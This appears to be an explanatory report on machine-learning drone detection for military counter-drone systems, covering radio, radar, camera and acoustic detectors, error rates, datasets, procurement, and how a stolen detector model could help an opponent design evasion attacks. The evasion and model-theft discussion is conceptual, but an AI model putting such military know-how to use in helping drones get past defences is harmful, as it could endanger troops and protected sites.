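# Machine-learning drone detection in the military and the theft of its models from defence contractors

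## What a counter-drone system does and what its detection model is

Machine-learning drone detection uses trained computer models to decide, from radar, radio, camera or sound data, whether a drone is in the air and, often, which type it is. Armed forces buy these models as part of a counter-drone system (C-UAS, for counter-unmanned aircraft system), which combines sensors, software, and weapons or jammers to find, identify and stop hostile drones. The trained model, or drone detector, is stored as files on the computers of the contractor that built it, often on those of the contractor's suppliers, and on equipment in the field. Someone who gains access to any of these machines may be able to copy it. Model theft, also called exfiltration, means taking the model, or software that contains it, without permission. A thief working for an opposing army could then study the copy for ways to get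 drones past the sensors.

### One drone, from first alert to wreck

An enemy unit might send a small quadcopter with a camera toward a forward base. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, places such a drone in Group 1, the lightest of five classes, which covers aircraft that weigh up to 20 pounds and fly below 1,200 feet and slower than 100 knots. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), a trade-press summary of a handbook by Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon body that coordinates drone defence, reports that small commercial drones typically fly at 100 to 500 feet and 20 to 45 miles per hour. At 45 miles per hour the quadcopter covers two kilometres in about 100 seconds, so a base that first detects it at that distance has less than two minutes to respond.

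The Army's steps for countering a drone are detect, identify, decide and engage, with tracking alongside them. To detect drones, a base can use radar, which bounces radio waves off objects; receivers that pick up a drone's radio signals; cameras that sense visible light or heat; and microphones. The Army considers no single type of sensor fully effective and recommends a mixture. Combining the sensors' output into one decision is called sensor fusion.

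Sources disagree about which sensor should raise the first alert. The FAA's *UAS Detection Technical Considerations*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, treats radar and radio receivers as the usual source of a first alert and cameras and microphones as ways to confirm it. *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Watling and Bronk, 2024), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends nearly the opposite for armies near a front line, where enemy sensors can typically pick up an active radar from 50 per cent farther away than the radar itself can detect anything. It would keep radar for aiming weapons and find targets with sensors that transmit nothing, including cheap microphones. The FAA's approach suits airports and RUSI's suits the front line, so a detector that works well in one setting may be of little use in the other.

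Once an object has triggered an alert, the unit tracks it. A track is a series of reports over time, each giving the object's location at one moment. The unit continues the track until it has stopped the drone or chosen to leave it alone.

Identification is harder. The Army defines it as determining whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile, and wants it to go down to make and model where possible. Watling and Bronk split the problem into two questions, what the drone is doing and whose it is. A crewed aircraft's type usually reveals its task, but a small drone's often does not, because the same airframe can carry a camera or a grenade. Ownership is even harder to determine, because both sides may fly the same commercial model and most small drones lack the power or lifting capacity for a transponder that answers a coded query. Even a perfect drone detector would not have stopped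 the 2024 attack on a US base in Jordan, where, by Watling and Bronk's account, the attacking drone followed the path of American drones on their way home and the air defenders presumed it was friendly.

The Army treats "decide" as two decisions, whether to engage and by what means. Standing orders limit when a unit may engage. Under "weapons free", it may engage any drone that it has not positively identified as friendly; under "weapons tight", only one that it has identified as hostile; under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. The same uncertain identification can therefore lead to a shot under one order but not under another. To engage, the unit jams the drone's control link or satellite navigation, or uses guns, nets or lasers, while other sensors keep tracking the drone in case the attempt fails. Afterwards soldiers collect the wreck, if it is safe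 to touch, and send it for examination, which is one way data on new drone types can reach the people who build detectors.

Other sources divide the sequence differently. Nieberg (2026), in *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide*, reports a four-step American version from September 2026 that merges tracking with identification and ends with a report up the chain of command. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, use seven steps and see room for machine learning in three of them (detection, tracking, and classification and identification), but not in the decision to shoot. The task force's handbook, as Inside Unmanned Systems summarises it, likewise confines AI to sorting data and flagging anomalies. In practice, the person who decides whether to shoot still relies largely on what the detector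 has reported. Janssens and Middeldorp point out that a commander cannot check a model's output in real time, and would hardly need the model if he could.

### Why makers turned to trained detectors

Older detection methods rely on rules written by engineers or on a library of known signatures. Such rules can miss drones. For example, an air-defence radar filters out slow returns to keep its display readable, which works when the targets are jets but also removes small drones, because they are slow. If the crew widen the filter to include them, the display fills with false returns, as Watling and Bronk saw when they watched air-defence crews track drones. Low-flying drones are even harder to pick out because the ground behind them adds more clutter.

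Signature libraries have a different weakness because they can only identify drones whose signatures they contain. *Counter-UAS Operations*, a short public explainer from the Department of Defense, describes how matching works for radio. The sensor measures a signal's physical properties, such as frequency, bandwidth, power, modulation and timing, and compares the combination with those of known drones. This works well as long as the opponent flies catalogued models over ordinary radio links. The Department adds that control over mobile-phone networks and fibre-optic cable is becoming more common, and a radio library can't match a drone controlled by cable. Libraries of drone shapes also go out of date quickly, because the shapes are fairly generic and makers change them often. The FAA warns buyers that detection technology can soon become obsolete for this reason.

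Detection is also hard because birds are about as large as small drones and fly in the same air, and because there are too many drones for any crew to examine their tracks one at a time. In August 2023 Watling and Bronk, looking at Ukrainian systems, counted between 1,000 and 1,300 Russian reconnaissance drones a day over Ukrainian positions, of the Orlan-10 and Zala types alone.

A trained detector replaces the engineer's rule with one that a computer derives from examples. *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)*, a 2020 survey by Wang, Liu and Song, describes early acoustic work that computed fixed properties of a recording's frequency spectrum and compared them. One such method could tell a drone's engine from a car's, though its performance varied with the weather. Later groups trained classifiers on labelled recordings, and one found that such classifiers could work well on clips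 of 240 milliseconds or less. Detection from radar, radio and camera data has also moved to trained models, with different networks for each. Libraries remain in use alongside the trained models, often as their training data.

However, a trained detector is reliable only for the kinds of objects in its training data. Janssens and Middeldorp illustrate this common problem with a hypothetical case. A start-up wins a tender with a radar model that scores best in both urban and rural tests. Nobody mentions that all its training data came from fixed-wing drones, and at a large public event the model misses a drone with rotors.

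### The parts of a trained detector

A thief may get some parts of a detector without the others, so it helps to follow one piece of data through. Suppose a receiver records a fraction of a second of radio traffic. *Preprocessing code* turns the recording into the form that the model expects, for instance a picture with time along one side and frequency along the other. The picture then goes into a neural network. The *architecture* is the plan of that network: how many layers of calculation it has, what each layer does, and which feeds which. The *weights* are the numbers that fill in the plan. In the simplest case a unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

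output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are inputs, and the w's and b are weights. During training, a computer runs labelled examples through the network, compares each result with the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the developer fixes the weights. The network then outputs a score for "drone", for example between 0 and 1. The *threshold* is the score at which the system raises an alarm.

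The weights this process produces are expensive but small. A network with ten million weights at four bytes each takes up 40 megabytes. The weights and the architecture are enough to run a copy of the model, but a thief without the preprocessing code will feed the copy the wrong kind of input and get meaningless scores until he works out what the code did.

The model can run without its *training data*, but the data may be the hardest part to replace. Watling and Bronk observe that modern software makes processing straightforward for acoustic sensors, while a library of drone sounds and an algorithm that can tell them apart are "valuable intellectual property". They also expect NATO members to have little difficulty obtaining signature data, because most of it already exists in Ukraine. Allies can ask for those recordings, whereas an opponent can record its own drones but cannot learn from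 this which sounds the other side's model recognises.

Where the detector runs largely determines where copies of it are stored. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of civilian work, distinguishes detection on board an aircraft, on a nearby "edge" computer, and at a ground station. The task force's handbook favours local edge processing for military use, so that a defence keeps working when the network fails. A detector that must work without a network has to be stored locally, so each fielded set carries a copy.

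Contractors do not usually publish inventories of who holds what, so the holders in the following table are inferred from how companies ordinarily build and ship such software. Individual contracts may differ. An integrator is the firm that joins components from several suppliers into one product.

| Part | Who is likely to hold a copy | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing code | Developer, integrator, every device that runs the detector | Which features of the sensor signal the system uses and which it throws away |
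| Architecture | Developer, cloud provider that hosts the training, integrator; devices, often in compiled form | The general design, enough to train a similar model but not to reproduce this one |
| Weights | Developer's servers and cloud storage, integrator, depots that load updates, fielded devices | With the architecture and the preprocessing code, the model's exact response to any input |
| Thresholds and settings | Integrator, depot, and the unit if it can adjust them on site | How high a score must be before an alarm sounds |
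| Training data and signature libraries | Developer, subcontractors that collect or label recordings, sometimes the armed forces that supplied them | Which drone types, places and weather the examples cover, and so which they leave out |

A buyer can know less about its detector than a competent thief would. In a second invented case from Janssens and Middeldorp, an army asks for the research design behind a radar model it has already bought, and the manufacturer refuses, citing trade secrecy. The army has the model's weights on its own equipment but does not know what the training data left out.

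### Missed drones and false alarms

A detector can fail to report a drone that is there, which is a missed detection, or report a drone where there is none, which is a false alarm. Its missed detection rate is the share of real drones that it fails to report.

The detection threshold sets the balance between missed drones and false alarms. In a made-up example, a site's sensors pick up 10 drones and 2,000 birds and other harmless objects in a day. With a high threshold, the detector reports 8 of the drones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless objects, which makes 20 false alarms. The operators decide that two missed drones are too many and lower the threshold. The detector now reports 9 drones, but it flags 5 per cent of the harmless objects, which makes 100 false alarms. The missed detection rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per cent, but the share of alarms that are real has also fallen,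 from 8 in 28 to 9 in 109. A crew that finds eleven out of twelve alarms to be false will soon stop hurrying to respond. Reducing both errors at once takes a better model, better data or a second sensor.

A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well a detector works. With the same numbers, the detector at the high threshold classifies about 98.9 per cent of all objects correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would do better, at about 99.5 per cent. In the invented army purchase, the contract requires 85 per cent accuracy, and the maker meets that figure with a detector trained only on data from clear, dry days.

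A missed drone can carry out a strike or direct artillery fire with its camera. False alarms can also do harm. At a large exercise in the United States in March 2024, Watling and Bronk watched a counter-drone system classify friendly troops' personal radios as drones and promptly knock out the squadron's communications. The right detection threshold depends on where the system is used. Khanfor and colleagues advise caution before responding to detections from patrolling aircraft, whose own movement produces spurious signals. A unit under attack might reasonably accept many more false alarms.

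### What a copy allows

An opponent with a working copy of a detector can test against it in private, as often as they like. They can feed in recordings of their own drones, change something, read the new score and try again, and the defenders see none of it. Without a copy, they have to send real drones against real defences. Each attempt risks an aircraft, gives the defenders fresh data, and shows the attacker little more than whether the drone got through. Changing what a sensor receives so that a trained detector misses or misclassifies the object is called an evasion attack. How much a copy speeds up developing such an attack depends on what the attacker already knew. A copy reproduces only the detector, not the other sensors on the site or the officer who looks at the screen.

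This report separates documented events, laboratory results and inferences because they are easy to confuse. A company statement or court record can establish that someone took particular files. An experiment can establish that altered inputs fool a detector under controlled conditions, usually a detector that the researchers trained themselves. The claim that an army has used stolen weights to get a drone past a particular fielded system remains an inference without evidence of the flight itself.

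## How learned detectors find a drone by radio, radar, camera and sound

Radio, radar, camera and sound detectors each need their own preprocessing code and training data, so they fail in different circumstances. In the last stage, all four often use a similar neural network, of a type first developed for photographs, to search the preprocessed data as if it were a picture.

### Radio

Most commercial drones exchange radio signals with a controller, and a receiver can pick up these signals without transmitting anything. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete radio detection pipeline built at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Its receiver took 122.88 million samples a second across the 2.4-gigahertz band, which many drones share with Wi-Fi. Each sample is a pair of numbers, called I and Q, that together give the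 strength and phase of the radio wave at one instant.

A list of samples does not show which frequencies are in use. The short-time Fourier transform recovers this by cutting the recording into short pieces and computing how much of each frequency every piece contains. For piece m and frequency k, the calculation is

X(m, k) = Σₙ x(n + mH) · w(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

where x is the recording, N is the number of samples in a piece, and H is the step from the start of one piece to the start of the next. The factor w fades each piece in and out, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that were not in the signal. Gazit and colleagues used pieces of 1,024 samples without overlap, converted the size of each X to decibels, and scaled the results to lie between 0 and 1. They then put 1,024 pieces side by side. This gives a spectrogram, a square picture of time against frequency. At their sampling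 rate the whole picture covers about 8.5 milliseconds, and one pixel covers about 8 microseconds by 120 kilohertz. A burst of transmission from a drone shows up as a bright rectangle, as long as the burst lasted and as tall as the band of frequencies it occupied.

Object detectors locate objects in a picture and draw a rectangular box around each one. Those of the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") pass the picture through a network once and output many candidate boxes, each with a score for every class of object. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions that might contain something and then classifying them. Both finish by deleting any box that largely overlaps a higher-scoring one. Gazit and colleagues further trained pretrained versions of Faster R-CNN and four YOLO detectors on spectrograms of four types of DJI drone. The networks take three colour channels as input,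 so the researchers used the same grey picture for all three.

They counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true rectangle by at least half of the area the two covered together. From these counts they computed average precision (AP), the area under the curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of objects found as the threshold changes. A perfect detector scores 1. On undisturbed signals, the five detectors reached an AP of 0.90 to 0.98 for one drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom. In live tests with that drone 3, 5 and 7 metres from the antenna, the detectors missed between 0.2 and 9.6 per cent of its signals.

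These figures are good, but the conditions were easy. The drones were switched on but not flying, the training recordings came from a shielded room, and the live tests took place in an office. The same detectors did far worse once the researchers transmitted a signal designed to mislead them. In open air, a signal from one kilometre away arrives about 40,000 times weaker than the same signal from five metres, before trees or buildings weaken it further. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) reports accuracies above 95 per cent for other spectrogram networks. It proposes a smaller network for the transmissions of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. This network skips the explicit frequency analysis so that it can run on the modest computers inside electronic-warfare equipment.

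A trained radio detector, like a signature library, cannot find a drone that receives its commands through an optical fibre or flies a stored route with its transmitter off. Lowering the threshold or retraining the network doesn't help, because the spectrogram shows only background. *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) lists both cases as limits of such methods and uses microphones instead. A drone that steers itself can still be detected by radio if it transmits live video.

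### Radar

Radar supplies its own signal, so it also works against a silent drone, but it has difficulty telling drones from birds. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) cites experiments in which small drones and birds had similar radar cross-sections, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar. The detector therefore has to rely on how the object's parts move or on its path through the air.

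The motion of the parts shows up through the Doppler effect. A surface moving toward the radar at speed v returns a wave whose frequency is higher by

f = 2v / λ

where λ is the wavelength. Take a radar at 10 gigahertz, with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, and a quadcopter approaching at 10 metres per second. Its body shifts the echo by about 670 hertz. If its propellers have a radius of 12 centimetres and turn 6,000 times a minute, the blade tips move at about 75 metres per second, and their echoes spread up to 5,000 hertz to either side of the body's. This spread is the micro-Doppler signature. A spectrogram of the echo shows it as a pattern that repeats with every turn of the blades, and a network can learn to recognise it as it would any other picture.

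A bird's wings also produce a pattern, but a much slower one. *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*, a 2026 study of short-range drone detection at set signal strengths, compares the two over half a second, during which the bird completes four wing beats and every type of drone completes at least 80 rotor cycles. A classifier trained on such signals separated birds from drones about 95 per cent of the time when the signal was 100 times stronger than the noise. It was much worse at telling three types of drone apart, with accuracy levelling off near 63 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

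A radar has to keep its beam on an object long enough, and get a strong enough echo, to resolve these patterns. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* that this makes micro-Doppler hard to use on cheap surveillance radars at long range, so they classify the track instead. They collected 9,949 tracks with a Chinese military counter-drone radar, with about 11 bird tracks for every drone track. The drones were DJI and Yuneec models flown for the study in straight lines, circles, sharp turns and hovers.

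Their model takes the first five points of a track. Each point has eight numbers that the radar measures, such as range, height and speed, and seven that the code derives from them, such as the change in speed since the last point. The network has about 169,000 weights, which would fit into 0.7 megabytes. On 611 test tracks it found 80 per cent of the drones and mistook 3.15 per cent of the birds for drones, so 64 per cent of its alarms were real. These percentages fit a test set of 40 drones and 571 birds, with 32 drones found and 18 birds mistaken for drones. The best rival network with the same inputs found 72.5 per cent, or three fewer drones, so the two networks could easily swap places with another test set. Older methods did clearly worse. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, found 10 of the 40 drones.

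Waiting for more points improves detection only up to a limit. With a scan every two seconds, collecting five points takes 10 seconds, during which a drone flying at 45 miles per hour covers 200 metres. Ten points raised the share of drones found to about 84 per cent but took 20 seconds. Fifteen points lowered it to 77 per cent, perhaps because fewer tracks were long enough to train on.

### Cameras and infrared

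A camera's output is already a picture, so it needs little preprocessing, but a distant drone covers very few pixels. If a camera 640 pixels wide covers an angle of 10 degrees, its view at 500 metres is about 87 metres across, and a drone 35 centimetres wide spans fewer than three pixels. A 4K camera with the same view would give the drone 15 pixels, but there would be 36 times as many pixels to search if the picture had the same shape. At such small sizes, drones and crows both look like dark smudges. *LAT-BirdDrone*, a dataset of video clips of targets no larger than 11 by 11 pixels, includes crows, sparrows, geese and magpies because their size and colour resemble those of small DJI drones. Its makers use it to train models on how the target moves across the picture, much as Tong and colleagues do with radar tracks.

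Peterson, Mayers and colleagues (2026), in *LRDDv3*, published one of the larger sets of training images, with 102,532 in 4K colour and 29,630 in infrared. They filmed from a second drone on 17 days over eight months, at distances of up to 200 metres, and the smallest drone occupies 12 pixels. They kept only five images a second because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. However, most of the images show a drone within 50 metres, and the drone is always a DJI Mini 3.

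Infrared cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they are useful at night. For *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center trained seven YOLO networks, of different sizes and from two generations, on three public datasets, one of them the infrared part of Peterson and colleagues' collection. Even the best combination of network and training data failed to detect more than 40 per cent of the drones. It missed most often when the drone was very small, when the background was a cluttered city, and when drone and background gave off about the same heat, a condition called thermal crossover. The choice of training data affected the results more than the size or generation of the network.

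This is partly because infrared datasets differ in ways that have little to do with drones. The sensor measures heat on a fine scale, and the camera compresses it to 256 shades of grey, usually adjusting the scale to whatever is in view, so the same drone can turn from bright to dim when a hot chimney enters the picture. Some datasets have timestamps or crosshairs printed over the image. Others repeat frames, because export rules limit some thermal cameras to fewer than nine images a second and the recording software fills the gaps. Some label boxes fit the drone's body tightly, others include the propellers, and a few in Peterson and colleagues' set barely touch the drone.

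A detector that misses a drone in 40 per cent of single images will not necessarily miss 40 per cent of flights. Misses come in long runs, because a tiny drone in front of a warm building is as hard to detect in the next image as in this one. If each image were an independent chance, a drone would escape ten images in a row only about once in 10,000 times. The same conditions also hamper software that follows a drone from frame to frame. *CST Anti-UAV* (2025) reports that the best of 20 tracking methods scored 35.92 per cent on its 220 infrared sequences of tiny drones in complex scenes, against 67.69 per cent on an earlier and easier dataset.

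### Sound

A drone's propellers make a tone whose pitch depends on how fast they turn. Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, a preprint with open code for acoustic detection, gives the formula for this blade-passing frequency:

f₀ = (number of blades × revolutions per minute) / 60

A two-bladed propeller at 6,000 revolutions per minute hums at 200 hertz, with overtones at 400, 600 and so on. Preprocessing code applies the same Fourier transform as for radio, usually groups the frequencies into bands that mimic human hearing, and passes the resulting spectrogram to a neural network. Car engines and generators also produce a low tone with overtones, so they are the sounds detectors usually confuse with drones.

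The pitch of a drone's sound can also reveal what it is doing. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (Marcoux and Grondin, 2026) describes a system, meant for places such as prisons, that listens for the sudden change in rotor speed when a drone drops its load. It identified 96 per cent of deliveries at up to 100 metres, with a false positive rate of 8 per cent.

One microphone can detect a drone, but finding its direction takes several, because the direction is calculated from small differences in when the sound reaches each one. For two microphones 20 centimetres apart, the delay ranges from zero when the drone is square on to about 0.6 milliseconds when it is in line with them. Shulman simulated a ring of eight microphones under noise ten times stronger than the drone's sound. The simplest method of combining their signals was off by about 4 degrees, or roughly 10 metres at a range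 of 150 metres, and better methods were off by about 2 degrees. A single array gives only a direction, so fixing a position takes at least two arrays some distance apart.

Short range is the main weakness of acoustic detection. Sound pressure halves with each doubling of distance, a loss of 6 decibels, and the air also absorbs the higher overtones. The sound of a drone 400 metres away has one eighth of the pressure it has at 50 metres and has lost much of its distinctive pattern. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, report effective detection up to 150 metres, a distance a drone flying at 45 miles per hour covers in under eight seconds. Microphones can give useful warning only if there are many of them and some are well forward of whatever they protect.

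Wind is the other weakness, since it rumbles at the low frequencies where the drone's tone lies. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) used more than 300,000 nine-second recordings from the Ukrainian company Zvook, with which all three are affiliated. Some came from microphones on communication towers and others from portable sets about a metre above the ground near the front. They first suppressed steady noise so that a drone's faint overtones would stand out. On recordings from active combat zones, their best system, which combined two networks, found 73.9 per cent of the clips with small drones, and 92.7 per cent of its alarms were correct. The drones included models on fibre-optic cable, which a radio detector would have missed. Clips that listeners had marked as distant were somewhat harder to detect than the rest.

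### False alarms when drones are rare

All these percentages come from test sets in which drones are common. At most guarded sites drones are rare, so a larger share of alarms are false. In an invented example, a radar at an airbase far from the front records 500 bird tracks a day, and its detector wrongly classifies 1 per cent of them as drones. One real drone passes each week, and the detector has a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

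- Bird tracks in a week: 7 × 500 = 3,500
- False alarms in a week: 1 per cent of 3,500 = 35
- Real alarms in a week: 95 per cent of 1 = 0.95
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.95 / (0.95 + 35) ≈ 2.6 per cent, or about 1 in 38

Finding every drone instead of 95 per cent would only raise the share of real alarms to 1 in 36. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could mistake no more than about one bird in 3,700 for a drone. Tong and colleagues' detector, which found 80 per cent of drones and mistook 3.15 per cent of birds for drones, would produce about 110 false alarms a week at this site, and only one alarm in 139 would be real. In the published test, 64 per cent of its alarms were real because one track in 15 was a drone.

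At a front-line position with 50 drones a day and the same number of birds, the detector from the example would still give 35 false alarms a week, but also more than 330 real ones, so nine alarms in ten would be real. A buyer therefore needs an estimate of how many drones and birds the site will have, as well as the detector's error rates. The number of false alarms also depends on how many decisions the detector makes. A microphone whose software judges consecutive nine-second clips makes 9,600 decisions a day, and if one in a thousand is a false alarm, each microphone raises almost ten a day.

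The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Thirty-five a week, or five a day, would be a small burden if each one only turned a camera toward the object, but intolerable if each one started a jammer next to a runway.

### Combining sensors

Using an alarm from one sensor to direct another is called cueing. The radar of Tong and colleagues passes its tracks to a camera with a visible-light and an infrared channel. The researchers used the camera to identify each track and label their training data, but an operator can use the same link to check an alarm. Cueing also lets the camera zoom in on the narrow patch of sky the radar points to, so that the drone covers far more pixels.

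In the airbase example, suppose a camera checks every radar alarm, confirming 90 per cent of real drones and wrongly confirming 5 per cent of birds. False alarms fall from 35 a week to fewer than two, and about one confirmed alarm in three is real, but the site now finds 86 per cent of drones instead of 95. If the camera instead judged every object and the site raised an alarm whenever either sensor reported a drone, the site would find 99.5 per cent of drones and have over 200 false alarms a week.

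This calculation optimistically assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently. A radar that classifies objects by their tracks and a camera with few pixels may both mistake a large bird gliding on still wings for a drone. If the camera wrongly confirmed 30 per cent of the birds that the radar had already misclassified, only about one confirmed alarm in 13 would be real. Fog weakens the camera while the radar still works, so requiring camera confirmation will then reject real drones. Combining two sensors helps most when they measure different things, as a radar and a microphone do.

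Cueing and checking are forms of decision fusion, in which each sensor makes a separate detection decision and a rule combines them. In raw-data fusion, one model receives the signals of all sensors before any threshold is applied, so that weak evidence can add up. Suppose a site raises an alarm only when the evidence is at least eight times likelier with a drone present than without. A faint radar echo is three times likelier with a drone present, and so is a faint hum. Under decision fusion, neither sensor reports a detection. If the two signals are independent, they are together nine times likelier with a drone present, which is enough for an alarm. Combining the sensors' scores instead of their decisions would also achieve this. Raw data can add more, for example by showing that the hum and the echo come from the same direction.

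Fusing raw data is harder than combining verdicts. The receiver in Gazit and colleagues' experiment would produce about 490 megabytes a second if it stored each I and Q value in two bytes, whereas a verdict with time and position takes a few hundred bytes. The sensors also need a common clock and exact positions. The training set has to contain the same drones recorded by all sensors at once, and few such sets exist. If a sensor fails or a unit replaces it with a different type, the network gets input unlike anything in its training, while a rule that combines verdicts can leave that sensor out. *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) applies raw-data fusion to one type of sensor, tracking drones from the raw signals of several radars.

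In 2020, Wang and colleagues ranked fusion as the most popular approach to drone detection, and Khanfor and colleagues recommend combining colour, infrared, sound and radio data to separate drones from birds. There is less evidence on how much fusion helps. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of detection methods, lists a system that outperformed camera-only detectors by adding radar signals, but its developers have not published the dataset, so others can't check the gain. A fair comparison of raw-data and decision fusion would need to run both methods on the same recordings from the same site. Until someone publishes one, the case for raw-data fusion rests mainly on the principle that weak evidence from several sensors adds up.

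### New sites and new drone types

Detectors usually do worse on data from places, seasons or equipment that their training data did not cover. Three studies from 2026 show that the size of the drop depends on how strictly the researchers kept training and test data apart.

| Detector and measure | Test data similar to the training or tuning data | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Zvook's earlier sound model, F1 score (Vilhurin and colleagues) | 96.4% on winter recordings | 69.1% on spring recordings from new front-line locations |
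| Combined sound model, F1 score (Vilhurin and colleagues) | 98.2% on winter recordings | 82.2% on the same spring recordings |
| Radar spectrogram classifier, accuracy averaged over six classes (Karahan and Şanlıöz) | 97.7% with a random split | 88.6% with the last files of each class held out |
| Random forest on public sound recordings, drones found at 5% false alarms (Shulman) | 93.7% with clips of one recording in both sets | 87.5% with whole recordings kept apart |

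The F1 score is a kind of average of the share of drones found and the share of alarms that are correct, and it is high only if both shares are high. For the combined sound model, most of the drop came from missed drones. It missed 3 per cent of the clips with small drones in the winter recordings and 26 per cent in the spring recordings. Part of the gap arises because Vilhurin and colleagues used the winter recordings to choose among versions of their models, which inflates the winter score. A public drone-sound model that they tested without retraining reached only 55.4 per cent on the spring recordings.

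The drop that Shulman measured occurs because the drone files in the public dataset he used are short clips cut from 257 longer recordings. A random split puts neighbouring clips, with the same drone and background noise, into both training and test data, so the classifier can score well by recognising the recording. Karahan and Şanlıöz (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive*, found a related problem in 4,849 published radar images. Neighbouring files resemble one another, for reasons not given in the archive. All 800 images of a mechanical bird are also half as wide and half as high as the others, so a network might identify the bird from traces of the image format. Karahan and Şanlıöz did not show that any network did so, but a classifier that relied on this shortcut would be unreliable in the field.

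A detector that works as well as before under each condition can still lose accuracy at a new site if difficult conditions are more common there. Suppose that it finds 95 per cent of drones against open sky and 50 per cent against buildings. In a test where nine drones in ten fly against the sky, it finds 90.5 per cent. In a city where seven in ten fly in front of buildings, it finds 63.5 per cent. The mix of backgrounds also differs within the CST Anti-UAV data that Lenhard and colleagues used, where jungle makes up 4 per cent of the training images and 19 per cent of the test images. Lenhard and colleagues also found that a detector trained on one dataset may do tolerably on another while the reverse fails, so a good result at one new site is weak evidence of how the detector will do at the next.

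Background noise can change while drones sound the same. Vilhurin and colleagues examined how a simple baseline version of their network represented each recording internally. Winter and spring drone clips were almost impossible to tell apart, but background recordings from near the front formed separate groups by season, and almost all the nearest neighbours of a winter background recording were other winter ones. Location changed along with season in their data, so the difference may come from wind and insects or from recording in different places.

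*Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images* (2026) points out that a radio classifier trained only on known drones will assign an unfamiliar one to a known type. An operator would then see the wrong model name, perhaps with a high score beside it. Developers can add a test for inputs unlike anything in the training data, but its threshold must balance missed new types against false alarms. Detecting a new drone without identifying its type is more likely to work if the drone shares physical characteristics with known ones. Any multirotor has a blade-passing frequency, while a manufacturer can change a radio protocol with a software update.

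Developers try to prepare a model for unfamiliar data by artificially varying the training data. Reuter and colleagues first train the network on a wide range of everyday sounds, then shift the pitch of recordings, mix in noise and imitate the response of other microphones. Vilhurin and colleagues mixed noise from the front line into their other recordings and added helicopters, jets and propeller aircraft as extra classes, so that the network had to learn finer differences than loudness. Without the tower recordings their training failed, because the small set contained only 441 clips of small drones from the ground microphones. With the additions, two combined networks trained on that small set reached 81.1 per cent on the spring recordings. Training on the full set, with 4,648 clips of small drones, raised the score by only about one point, probably because the extra clips came from the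 same controlled field tests and so added little new information about the front line.

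## Which armed forces use learned drone detection, and how well it is shown to work

Most of the error rates given so far come from researchers who describe their test data and report their misses. Armed forces buy finished products, and the companies and ministries behind those products publish much less. As of late 2026, Ukraine uses trained detectors in combat. The United States has some in the field and has contracts for many more counter-drone systems. The Netherlands, Britain and Australia are between trial and roll-out. Companies call many kinds of software "AI", so a contract for an "AI-enabled" system does not prove that a trained model does the detecting.

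### United States

The Pentagon created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in August 2025, and by the end of September 2026 it had awarded counter-drone contracts with a combined ceiling of more than $5 billion. It awarded ten of them, worth up to $4.15 billion together, in a single round that month to support Domestic Shield, a programme to protect important sites inside the United States. *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) lists the companies. Each contract fixes terms and a maximum value, and the government places its orders later. When officials announced the round, they had committed $50 million, about 1.2 per cent of its ceiling. The rest depended on Congress, which had not passed a budget for the fiscal year starting on 1 October.

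Officials did not name the products they intend to order. The equipment ranges from rifle sights and robotic weapon stations to compact radars and long-range tracking cameras, according to Smith (2026) in *Army Awards 10 Counter-Drone IDIQs Worth $4.2B*. Any of these could contain a trained detector, but a radar can also follow a drone using fixed rules, so the list does not show how much learned detection the Army is buying.

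DroneShield, an Australian maker of radio detectors and jammers, is one of seven firms that can each receive up to $500 million. The machine-learning part of its system is probably the SensorFusionAI software. In *Meeting the US Air Force's Urgent Needs in Counter-UAS*, Twining, who directs the company's work for the US Air Force, says the software detects, identifies and classifies drones and reduces false alarms, but he does not give a false-alarm rate.

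CACI International's SkyValor is a trailer that detects and jams drones. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force ordered four units for evaluation, tested the system for two days in Arizona and approved it for use across the military. In July 2026 the task force signed a three-year contract for up to $500 million, with a first order for unnamed critical sites. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's counter-drone task force inks $500M contract for SkyValor*, CACI claims that the system can target drones more than 40 miles away in some cases, using "automated sense and shoot algorithms". That phrase could describe a trained classifier or a signature library with rules attached.

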